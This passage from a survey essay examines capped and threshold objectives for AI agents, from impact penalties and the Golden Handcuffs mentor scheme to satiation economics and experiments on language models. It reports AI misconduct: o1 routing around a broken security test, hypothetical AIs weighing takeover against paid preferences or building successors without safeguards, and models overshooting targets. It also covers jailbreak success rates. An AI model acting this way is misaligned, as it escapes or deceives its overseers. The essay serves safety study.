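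The rule can also make a robot interfere with changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that some penalties for side effects give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including those caused by other agents. If a flood spreads the wetland from 4 units to 6, for example, a robot that has to hold it at 4 must drain the other 2. The paper traces some of these incentives to the choice of baseline, the state from which a penalty measures change. Its alternative compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had just done nothing, so floods and other people's projects don't count against the agent.

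People can also update the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state if the robot minimizes its impact and if, at each step, people have it trade off the two attributes to which their utility is most and least sensitive. Suppose people have 8 units of output, 4 of wetland and 1 of orchard, and value the sum of the three square roots. They first ask the robot to trade output for orchard, which gives 4.5 units of each. Next they ask it to trade one of these for wetland, and further rounds bring all three towards 4.33. This method, though, requires people to observe every attribute and know how much they care about it, and the robot must not obstruct the updates.

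### Meeting a target on average

An agent that stops at a threshold must track how much it has already produced. If the threshold is 10 units, an agent that has made 9 needs one more, while an agent in the same place that has made none needs 10. Tercan and Prabhu report that a common learning method for thresholded objectives ignores rewards already received, and that it fails on other problems too.

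Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that carries its remaining target forward from step to step. People give it an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more quantities. The range can be a single number, such as an expected output of exactly 10. The agent has a model of its environment, from which it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach after each action. With one quantity and a single number as its target, it then repeats four steps:

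1. It picks a candidate action, using any criterion it likes.
2. If the target lies within the range reachable after that action, it takes the action.
3. If not, it finds a second action whose range lies on the other side of the target, and chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average right.
4. When it sees what happened, it sets a new target for the new situation. It sets these targets so that their average over everything that could have happened equals the old target.

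Suppose the target is 10 and the candidate action can lead only to totals between 6 and 8. The agent pairs it with one that can lead to totals between 12 and 14. It chooses each action with 50% probability, then aims for 8 after the first and 12 after the second.

The fourth step sets the agent's new target in proportion to the range it can reach. Suppose the next season is equally likely to be wet, when the agent can make 0 to 8 units, or dry, when it can make 8 to 16. Its average output can then be anywhere from 4 to 12, and its target of 10 is three quarters of the way up that range. The agent aims three quarters of the way up the range for whichever season comes, which is 6 units in a wet season and 14 in a dry one, for an average of 10. Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets any feasible aspiration in a finite environment where no situation occurs twice.

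An agent like this has no reason to keep checking its work. If there is a 1% chance that its output will be lost, it can plan to make about 10.1 units, which brings the expected total to 10. It gains nothing from greater certainty. But the actual total can still be far above or below 10. At R = 15, making 14 units in a dry season leaves room for only 1 unit of wetland. Like a satisficer, the agent can also accept long-shot gambles. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low.

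That preference is one use of the free choice in the first step, and others concern safety. An agent could favour actions close to a default policy learned from people, much as a quantilizer favours its base distribution. It could also avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or chose to. For example, an agent with the keys to a fleet of excavators has a high disordering potential even if it never uses the machines. In a world without chance events, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about.

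The measure doesn't refer to wetlands, so people can use it without listing what they care about. For the same reason, it can favor destroying a wetland. Once the wetland is gone, the agent can no longer flood, dredge or drain it, so destroying it may lower the agent's disordering potential. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any of these safety criteria. Their agent chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions that do well on the criteria. They argue that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way, although that depends on how common harmful actions are.

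People who do know what they want to protect can put it into the aspiration. For example, they could ask for at least a 95% chance of 10 units of output and at most a 1% chance of losing the wetland.

### Giving the agent something to lose

A bounded reward can also make an agent cautious if the agent thinks something terrible might happen. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an agent whose actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has reason to avoid trying anything new, because doing so could raise its reward only slightly but might, as far as it knows, lower it drastically.

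Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 from its usual plan. A new scheme would give a reward of 1, but with probability q it gives −L forever instead. The scheme's expected value is 1 − (L + 1)q, so with L = 999 the agent tries it only if q is below one in 10,000. Rewards must have a ceiling, because otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh the risk.

The agent can't use experience to rule out the terrible outcome. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such program behaves like the real world until the first time the wetland disappears, and then gives a reward of −L forever. Because the wetland has never disappeared, all the evidence so far fits this program as well as it fits the true one. This program is longer than the true one only by the description of the event that triggers the change,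 so the agent is most wary of unprecedented events that are simple to describe.

It hands control to a mentor, which is a trusted person or AI policy, in two situations:

- If the predicted value of its own best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent −L is enough to cause this, even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward.
- At random times, a mentor takes over for a while so that the agent can learn from it. The chance of this is t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

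Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows barely faster than T^(2/3), so their share shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the expected number of handovers for safety is finite however long the agent runs, though their upper bound rises in proportion to L.

The safety theorem concerns any event that a program of K bits can recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. If

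L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent's own optimization never causes the event before a mentor has caused it. The guarantee covers all sufficiently simple events at once, so nobody has to list them. But every extra bit of description doubles the L required. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of about a million times 2^C, and one that takes 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, needs more than 10^300 times 2^C. Raising L also makes the agent more conservative about everything else.

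The protection weakens as mentors repeat the event. If L is a thousand times the minimum for "a wetland disappears", mentors would have to cause the first 36 disappearances before the agent's own optimization could cause one. In an economy where mentors routinely drain wetlands, the agent could soon do the same.

Growth also brings good things that have never happened before, and the agent doesn't distinguish them from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't achieve a result that requires better-than-human performance if its mentors can't. No computer can run the agent exactly as they define it. They also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

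### How much each method has to know

| Method | Must people name the wetland? | What must be observed | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped output first, wetland second | Yes | The wetland | A cap that the economy can reach |
| Efficient robot | No | Changes in every attribute | A cap and a good starting state |
| Impact-minimizing robot | No | Every attribute | The ability to hold them all constant |
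| Aspiration-based agent | Only to guarantee its protection | Whatever the aspiration and safety criteria cover | An accurate model of the environment |
| Golden Handcuffs | No | Some sign of the loss that is simple to describe | A large L and careful mentors |

For a wetland that people have thought of, the lexicographic rule is the most efficient, because it takes one extra measurement and makes full use of growth. The other methods matter more for things that nobody listed. Of these, the two robots need the most information, since anything their sensors miss is unprotected. Golden Handcuffs needs less, because many different losses might show up in the same few observations, but a loss that leaves no trace in the agent's record can't trigger a handover.

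Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem can protect even unobserved things in one special case. If the mentors are short programs, the event "the agent does something that none of its mentors would ever do" has a short description, so a large enough L prevents it. Birdsong is then as safe as the mentors' habits make it, even if nobody measures it. Human mentors aren't short programs, so this version of the guarantee is practical only with very simple artificial mentors.

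## If a satiated agent leaves resources over, does anyone else get them?

The methods so far shape what an optimizer does with its own surplus, but the surplus might also reach other people if the optimizer sold it, gave it away or let them take it. Economists usually rule out such surpluses by assuming that preferences are locally non-satiated, meaning that every bundle of goods has a strictly better bundle arbitrarily close to it. The objective 1 − e^(−x/5) meets this condition, but the proxy min(x, 10) fails it at 10 units and above.

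The assumption matters for the first welfare theorem, which states that competitive markets lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone picks the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, and supply equals demand. Suppose some alternative did help one person and harm nobody:

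1. The person who gains must receive a bundle they couldn't afford, or they would have bought it already.
2. Everyone else must receive a bundle worth at least their whole budget. If it were worth less, local non-satiation would guarantee a slightly different bundle that they could afford and would like better.
3. The alternative therefore costs more in total than everything in the economy is worth, so it isn't feasible.

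In an economy with one good, suppose A owns 15 units and is satiated at 10, while B owns 2 and always wants more. At a price of $1 per unit, A can afford 15 units and gains nothing by holding fewer, and B can afford 2. Together they hold all 17 units, so this is an equilibrium. But moving 5 units to B would leave A just as content and raise B from 2 to 7. The proof fails at the second step because 10 units are enough for A and cost $5 less than A's budget.

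No other equilibrium does better. At any positive price, B can afford only 2 units, so supply equals demand only if A holds the other 15. At a price of zero, B's demand has no limit, so supply can't meet it. A doesn't care who has the 5 spare units, but B has nothing to offer for them. If growth raises A's holding to 150 units, A has 140 to spare and B still has 2.

Trade could get the surplus to B if A wanted something else. If A liked music and B could sing, A would hand over the 5 units for a single song. But then A isn't fully satiated, and B gets the units only if nobody else offers to sing for fewer.

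### Taking instead of trading

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, replace trade with force. They rank everyone by strength, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without giving anything up. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a textbook chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, mention seniority, rhetoric and charm as non-physical forms of power. Each person can consume only a limited amount. Without that limit, the strongest would take everything. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if nobody can do better by taking unclaimed goods or the goods of a weaker person. If the strongest person chooses first, then the second strongest from what remains, and so on, the result is a jungle equilibrium.

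If A is stronger than B, A takes 10 of the 17 units and B gets 7. B therefore does better under coercion than in the market. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the jungle equilibrium is unique and Pareto efficient under smoothness conditions that give each person a single best choice.

B's good fortune depends on whether 10 units is the most A can hold or only the most A wants. In the jungle model, A can't hold more than 10, so the rest must go elsewhere. If A could hold 15 but wanted only 10, A could keep all 15 and the allocation would still be an equilibrium, because A would gain nothing by giving up the extra 5 and B would be too weak to take them. So the limited appetites of the strong help the weak only if the strong also let go of what they don't use. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that people's desire for wealth has a limit, since wealth also brings influence and status, but they leave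 those motives out of the model.

Piccione raises a further problem, with production, in the paper's closing remarks. If there are several ways to produce what the strongest person wants, that person has no reason to choose the one that leaves most for the others. The dirty production method in the wetland example harmed others in a similar way.

### When there is enough for everyone

*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) compares the two systems when people choose occupations before they learn how strong they will be. When resources are plentiful, meaning that a feasible arrangement can satiate everyone at once, the market and the jungle give people the same total benefit. When resources can satiate one person but not everyone, the jungle can do worse. The strongest person keeps taking units until satiated, even if the last few would be worth far more to someone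 else, who could buy them in a market.

Suppose two people each value x units at 10x − x²/2, which peaks at 10 units. The market divides the budget R equally, while in the jungle the stronger person takes 10 and the weaker gets the rest.

| Budget R | Total value, market | Total value, jungle | Weaker person's units, jungle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 68 | 2 |
| 15 | 93.75 | 87.5 | 5 |
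| 20 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The gap is (20 − R)²/4, so growth closes it completely. Once there is enough for both, it no longer matters who is stronger.

This is encouraging, but it depends on two features of the model. First, everybody always values more money, so a person with enough goods will still sell the surplus, which rules out the market failure between A and B. Second, the tie-breaking rule is generous. Carbajal and colleagues let each person choose among all the arrangements that stronger people like equally well, so whatever the stronger people are indifferent to goes to the next strongest. They note that other equilibria can exist, and that their definition of equilibrium doesn't by itself guarantee efficiency.

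Whether a weaker agent gets the leftovers can depend on a tiny difference in how much the stronger agent values them. In one example, two people trade a single good, and each can gain or give up at most one unit. The weaker person values a unit at 1. If the stronger person values it at exactly zero, the weaker person takes a unit and gains 1. If the stronger person values it at a millionth, the stronger person takes a unit from the weaker one, who loses 1.

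### Could an AI choose to want little?

The same issues arise in a dispute about superintelligent AI. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) says he isn't very afraid that such an AI would destroy humanity, because an AI able to rewrite its own utility function could give itself a bliss point, a state that nothing could improve on. Local non-satiation would then fail, and the AI would have no use for endless water, energy or land. Smith suggests giving fairly smart AIs this ability so that each can turn into a "harmless stoner". Marginal Revolution reprints the passage in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*.

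Whether an AI would use this ability depends on what it already wants. A maximizer of x would refuse to use it, just as it would refuse to become a satisficer. An AI that valued being satisfied, by whatever means, might use it gladly, but it could still want resources to protect that satisfaction.

Smith also points out that people's consumption of goods has levelled off in rich societies as they spend more on services. This is some evidence that the desire for material things can stop growing. But even after consumption stops rising, it can still be too high to leave enough for whatever else lives on the land.

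Developers might replace a contented AI. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call this a failure and build a different one. Even if most AIs could reach a bliss point, companies would keep replacing them until they had one that kept working.

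A couple of months after his post, Smith became much more pessimistic about AI. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says the simple explanation is that he was in a worse mood, which is no reason to think the bliss-point argument is wrong.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's main target is the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to catch all its light, a structure called a Dyson shell. Leaving a hole for Earth would cost the AI the share of sunlight that falls on Earth. With r as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, that share is

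πr²/(4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10),

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. For the businessman Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, the same share would be about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't give somebody $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would need a reason to want what the $77 paid for.

The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could buy Earth's sunlight from the AI. Under the law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But this compares trade with no trade, and the AI could also simply take the light. If people could use the sunlight to make goods worth 1 to the AI, and the AI could use it to make goods worth 100, the AI would gain more by taking it than by any trade.

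Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity. Rich people do sometimes spare a little, but they give it to causes they care about, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. A stronger objection was that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which seems easier to grant than a gift. An AI that respected existing claims, or disliked disturbing things, would treat the two requests differently. But its reason to spare Earth would then be one of those preferences, not the size of the solar system.

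If the AI cares even slightly about people, having more resources can make it more willing to spare Earth, depending on the shape of its utility function. Suppose its resources grow from one sun to a thousand. If its utility is linear in energy, letting sunlight through to Earth reduces its utility by the same amount as before, so growth doesn't make a weak preference for sparing Earth any more effective. If its utility is 1 − 1/x, with x measured in suns, the reduction is a million times smaller. A preference far too weak to save Earth at first could then save it later, if Earth still existed.

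### Does one insatiable want spoil the rest?

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes some AI will want all the sunlight, when all of them might instead stop at a few gigawatts. One reason he gives for this assumption is the insatiable-component argument, used earlier against capping x alone. Training might produce a utility function with a hundred components, and he thinks at least one of them would probably always benefit from a little more energy. He adds that limits on space, time and effort would make such a function more complicated.

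He also cites OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a computer during a security test. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model found another opening, started a new copy of the target and had it print the secret text the model was looking for. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence for insatiability, because finding the text completed the task.

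The hundred pieces could also help people. Even if one piece always favors more energy, another might favor human survival, and that piece would need very little weight to justify leaving a hole in the shell. But the AI might satisfy that piece in a way people would hate. One reader imagines an AI that values a particular computation found in human brains and fills the world with chips that imitate it.

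The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related point about chimpanzees. Many people care about them and try to protect them, but they are still endangered because other people want land and wood. Plenty of land elsewhere doesn't save them, because people can use that land and the chimpanzees' habitat too.

### Is the AI satisfied before or after it uses up Earth?

Even an AI whose wants can all be satisfied starts on Earth, as the supplement points out, so the size of its cap matters. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. An AI that was satisfied with 5 gigawatts would stop at about one part in 35 million of that, which is 25 doublings short of the full amount. An AI that wanted the full output of one star would pass Earth's share of sunlight 31 doublings before it was satisfied. Only the first AI is likely to leave much of Earth alone, even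 though both have satiable goals.

The damage could start well before an AI used all of Earth's sunlight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. But an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck people's habitat. He considers the by-products of rapid industrialization a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson shell. For example, if an AI used fusion power equal to 1% of Earth's sunlight and released the heat on Earth, it would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much warming as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

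An AI could avoid much of this by growing more slowly or moving its industry away. Smith proposes speeding up the development of space, which suits computers and robots better than people. An AI might then expand in orbit before it expanded on the ground, if it found orbit easier. But even an AI that didn't mind the delay would need a reason to choose the slower path, and competition with other AIs would give it a reason to hurry.

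### Paying an AI what it cheaply wants

So far, people have had nothing to offer a satiated AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests a way to change this while developers still have control. Training can give an AI preferences that nobody intended, and some of them are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high reward for each task without caring what developers do with the result. Developers could run the training update with the maximum reward and then not deploy the updated model. The AI would get what it wanted as long as nobody caught it undermining the developers' control.

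To set the payment, Redwood Research proposes offering the AI a choice on real tasks. It can take a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. If it loses the gamble, it gets the same neutral outcome it would get if caught misbehaving. Developers adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options, then pay S throughout deployment.

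An AI with only such preferences should try to take over only if

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that developers will pay.

If the AI is 90% confident, it needs a chance of success above about 89%, but if it is only 50% confident, a 50% chance is enough. Developers therefore have to keep their promises even during experiments, and the AI has to be able to tell that they do.

The proposal doesn't work on an AI that wants lasting power or influence over future models, because developers can't safely grant those things. The result may be worse with mixed motives, such as Redwood Research's example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once developers have satisfied the 90%, the ambitious 10% is almost all that drives the AI's behaviour, although it would still risk losing its payments if caught. This is the insatiable-component problem again,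 and satisfying the other motives could make it worse. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to be fairly confident that nothing more dangerous will replace the satisfied motives.

The AI might also get lazier. If a coding agent keeps going after its tenth failed test because of the reward, guaranteeing that reward could lead it to give up. Further training might fix this, but might also teach the AI to want more than developers can easily give. But an AI that no longer had to worry about its score might do more honest work on tasks that are hard to check, such as safety research. Redwood Research considers this the most promising use.

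The biggest current obstacle is finding out what an AI wants. In a small trial, Claude 4.6 Opus generally denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose a $50 charitable donation in one of two attempts and refused to choose in the other. Two conversations can't show whether it lacked such preferences or had a reason not to reveal them.

Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work for AIs vastly more powerful than people, and a bigger budget for developers wouldn't change that. The AI already gets nearly everything it wants that developers can easily provide, so spending more would add little loyalty. If the AI becomes more confident that it could take over than that developers will keep providing these things, they have nothing more to offer it.

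## What have experiments with capped or threshold objectives found?

The arguments about caps so far assume that an agent with a capped objective will pursue it. Experiments on learning agents and language models give some reason to doubt this, though most of them test whether an agent can stay near a target, which is slightly different from a cap. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes the two. In homeostatic regulation, a model of animal behavior, an agent loses value both above and below its ideal level. A sated agent loses value only for a shortfall, because it has no reason to make itself hungry again.

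With a target of 10 units of output x, the homeostatic objective is −|x − 10|, and the sated objective, which is a flat cap, is min(x, 10) apart from a constant. Producing an 11th unit lowers the homeostatic score but leaves the sated score unchanged. An agent that overshoots in a homeostatic test has therefore ignored a penalty that a flat cap would not impose.

### Learning to stop eating

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) extends Leike and colleagues' gridworlds to test this kind of objective. In the simplest version, an agent in a small room can earn unlimited points by eating. In the homeostatic version, it also loses points for being too hungry or too full. A third version adds a similar target for drink.

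Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The table compares the best-scoring version of each with a random agent, an agent that follows handwritten rules, and the language model GPT-4o mini, which had only one trial per task. The room's layout changed between episodes.

| Agent | Unlimited food | Food target | Food and drink targets |
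|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |

DQN is the most informative case because it collected unlimited food almost perfectly but did no better than chance when it had to eat the right amount. A2C hardly learned to eat, so its failure is weak evidence about targets. When Pihlakas kept the layout fixed, the best DQN score on the food target improved to −72.91, still far below what a few simple rules scored.

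These averages combine the penalties for hunger and fullness, so we can't tell from them whether DQN overate or starved. But they show that a standard algorithm may not learn to stay within a limit even when the limit is written into the reward.

### Language models that run past their targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did not use a room and instead gave language models the numbers directly. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in 10 runs of 100 steps per task. At each step, the model read its current levels and chose how much to consume from an unlimited supply. The levels also rose or fell at random. The model saw a reward after every action, and small deviations from the target carried no penalty.

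Both models mostly succeeded with one target, including at waiting when the level was too high. When they had two independent targets, both repeatedly drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource and finished 227 above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by about 5 units at a time until it was taking 325 units in a single step, and it finished 10,978 above the target.

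A third run shows that the model could have recovered. The second level was 48 above its target, and it fell to 31 over the next four steps while the model consumed almost none of that resource. The model then started taking 5 units at nearly every step and finished 131 above the target.

Another task used an objective that flattens without reaching a cap. The model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources, and each further unit of a resource was worth less than the last. An optimizer would keep the totals roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so at first, but from the 11th step it collected only the first resource, and it finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. One GPT-4o mini run with this hint ended with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of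 the other.

The models did not always take too much. When they harvested potatoes that regrew faster if more remained, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many, but GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock reach its maximum and then took too few. In one run, GPT-4o mini repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a forum post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that some runs succeeded to the end, but that a model that started to run away usually didn't recover. They prefer individual logs to averages because failures start at different steps and can affect either resource, so averaging hides them. Counting failed runs would avoid that problem, although ten runs per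 model are too few to give a precise rate. If 5 of 10 runs failed, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### Why did the models run away?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four explanations but didn't test them:

- The model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions.
- It falls back on a general habit of maximizing, perhaps learned in training.
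- Training adds rewards together linearly, which favours pursuing one objective at the expense of another.
- Long, repetitive tasks shift the model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

The models probably did not fail because they ran out of memory, since their context windows were far from full when the failures began. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours the first explanation but does not explain why the failures appear only with several objectives.

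*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes experiments that could separate these explanations. The most direct one hides the history and shows the model only its current levels, which contain all the information it needs to act well. If the runaway behavior then stops, seeing its own past actions probably caused it. If the model keeps consuming when a level is already far too high, copying past actions can't be the whole explanation. Pihlakas also plans to measure how often and how early failures occur.

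Whatever the cause, the theory of satiated optimizers doesn't predict these failures. A maximizer of −|x − 10| would stop at 10, but these models kept going after their rewards had become negative. Because the models didn't follow a correct cap, the results show that designers also have to check whether an agent pursues its objective over a long run. A test of 20 steps would have missed some of the failures. The results don't show that a capped objective is unsafe for an agent that does pursue it.

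### Holding safety above a threshold

A second group of methods uses thresholds as floors. In the satisficing alignment of Chehade and colleagues (2025), a language model maximizes one reward, with no cap, while keeping others above set levels. The method works like the law in the wetland example that forbids shrinking the wetland below 3 units, so all the growth goes to output.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, apply a threshold to safety. Their method, SafeThink, uses a separate reward model to score the safety of each step a reasoning model takes before answering. If the score falls below the threshold, SafeThink rejects the step and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" before the reasoning model tries again. Ghosal and colleagues chose this phrase to make safe steps likely while changing the model's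 behaviour as little as possible.

Researchers tested SafeThink on six open-source models that handle both images and text, using four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. On one set, it cut the attack success rate for LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%. On another, it cut the rate for R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, barely changed, going from 65.20% to 65.00%. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

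In their experiments, GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses safe once the safety score had passed the threshold. Higher scores didn't raise this share much, which supports stopping at the threshold. But GPT-4 still judged roughly one in ten of the responses that passed to be unsafe, and capping the score doesn't correct such errors.

Second, Ghosal and colleagues tried sampling up to 20 candidate steps without the phrase and keeping the safest, but the result still fell short of the threshold. With the phrase, 2 candidates were enough. Picking the best of 20 can raise a step's probability by a factor of at most 20, the same kind of limit as in a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Here the limit worked against safety, because a model under attack almost never produces a safe step. Inserting the phrase changes the base distribution, which more sampling can't do.

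### Capping the reward during training

Developers could also apply the cap during training to address the old problem of overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized language models against a learned proxy reward and found that quality, as measured by a separate reward model, rose and then fell.

The formula for penalized training from the discussion of quantilizers shows how a cap could reduce the effect of a scoring mistake. Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 9 and gets it, but a flattering answer gets 12 by mistake. With λ = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by about 20. If developers squash the score x to 1 − e^(−x/5), the factor is only about 1.08. If they cap the raw score at 9 instead, the two answers tie and training favours neither.

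Squashing protects the model only while optimization stays weak. If developers raise λ to 40 to make up for the smaller scores, the factor returns to about 20. Capped scores stay tied at any λ. But a cap has no effect on mistakes at scores below it, so it has to sit at or below the score where the mistakes begin.

Squashing also changes how a model trades one reward against another, which is why Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend it. They point out that a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant combined its two rewards linearly. If an agent divides 10 units between a and b to maximize 1.1a + b, it puts all 10 into a. If it maximizes 1.1√a + √b, it puts about 5.5 into a and 4.5 into b. They suggest that training with curved rewards like these would teach models to balance rewards, but they haven't tried it.

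### Do models act as though extra gains matter less?

A model might behave as though its objectives flatten out even if no one trained it to. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of either of two prizes, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched.

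In one version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, for an average of 10. A maximizer of min(x, 10) would value this gamble at 5 tokens, and a maximizer of 1 − e^(−x/5) would value it at about 3.4. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues count the last figure as perfect risk neutrality because the sure amounts offered were in whole tokens. They think newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value and choose the larger number.

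They also varied the stakes. Each gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the average each model valued the gamble, and what three utility functions would predict.

| Model or utility function | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | At most 4% either way | At most 4% either way |
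| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Logarithm of x (no ceiling) | 13% | 13% |
| 1 − 1/x (ceiling, never satiated) | 25% | 25% |
| min(x, 1,000) (satiated at $1,000) | 0% | No preference |

None of these models behaved like an agent with a fixed cap. Such an agent would value a gamble at its average prize while all the prizes were below the cap, and would be indifferent between options once all the prizes were above it. The four newer models instead became gradually more cautious as the stakes rose a millionfold. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the bounded function 1 − 1/x at the highest stakes, but GPT-5.6 Sol's discount was smaller than even the logarithm predicts.

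As Mikaelson and colleagues note, the benchmark wasn't designed to measure whether extra gains matter less. An agent may prefer a sure amount because it has little use for more money or because it dislikes risk, and its choices don't show which reason applies. Risk neutrality is easier to interpret, because a model that maximizes the expected number of tokens is probably treating every token as equally valuable. Claude Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a human, so its choices don't come from a single fixed utility curve.

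The clearest threshold effect involved floors. When the prompt said that a bad result would trigger a consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models chose cautiously, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. When the prompt named no such consequence, their caution depended much more on the wording. Designers may therefore get steadier behaviour by stating what happens at a threshold, although the experiment tested hypothetical choices, not long tasks.

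### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives an agent a capped objective and a growing surplus while separately measuring something the objective omits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose supplied unlimited resources, but consuming them harmed only the quantities the models were supposed to control. Leike and colleagues kept a hidden score for damage, but their agent had no surplus to manage. A test could combine the two:

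1. Give the agent a simulated economy and ask for 10 units of output. Include a wetland of 5 units that draws on the same budget but doesn't appear in the instructions or the reward.
2. Run the task with budgets of 15, 20 and 100, and compare x with min(x, 10) as the objective.
3. In some runs, make the count of output unreliable and let the agent spend resources on checking it. Vary what each check costs.
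4. Record output, wetland, checking and idle resources at every step, for at least 100 steps.

For an agent that pursues its objective well, the theory makes different predictions in each condition. The last two rows use the earlier assumptions that success counts as 1, the initial chance of failure is 1%, and each unit of checking halves that chance.

| Objective and conditions | Predicted wetland |
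|---|---|
| x | None at any budget |
| min(x, 10), reliable count | Anything from 0 to 5 units, depending on the tie-breaking rule |
| min(x, 10), unreliable count, free checks | None at any budget |
| min(x, 10), unreliable count, each check costs 0.001 | Room for 2 units at R = 15 and all 5 from R = 18 |

A language model might spare a wetland because it learned in training that wetlands matter. The experimenters should therefore repeat the test with a neutral label such as "stock B", and compare capped and uncapped runs under the same label. They would also need many more than ten runs. If they saw no losses in 300 runs, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of loss was below 1%.

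The record of each step would help explain any losses. If the agent drains the wetland to get resources for more checking, the doubt argument is probably right. If it stops at the cap for many steps and then drains the wetland to make output far above 10, the cause is more likely the kind of drift that Pihlakas and Kuriakose found.
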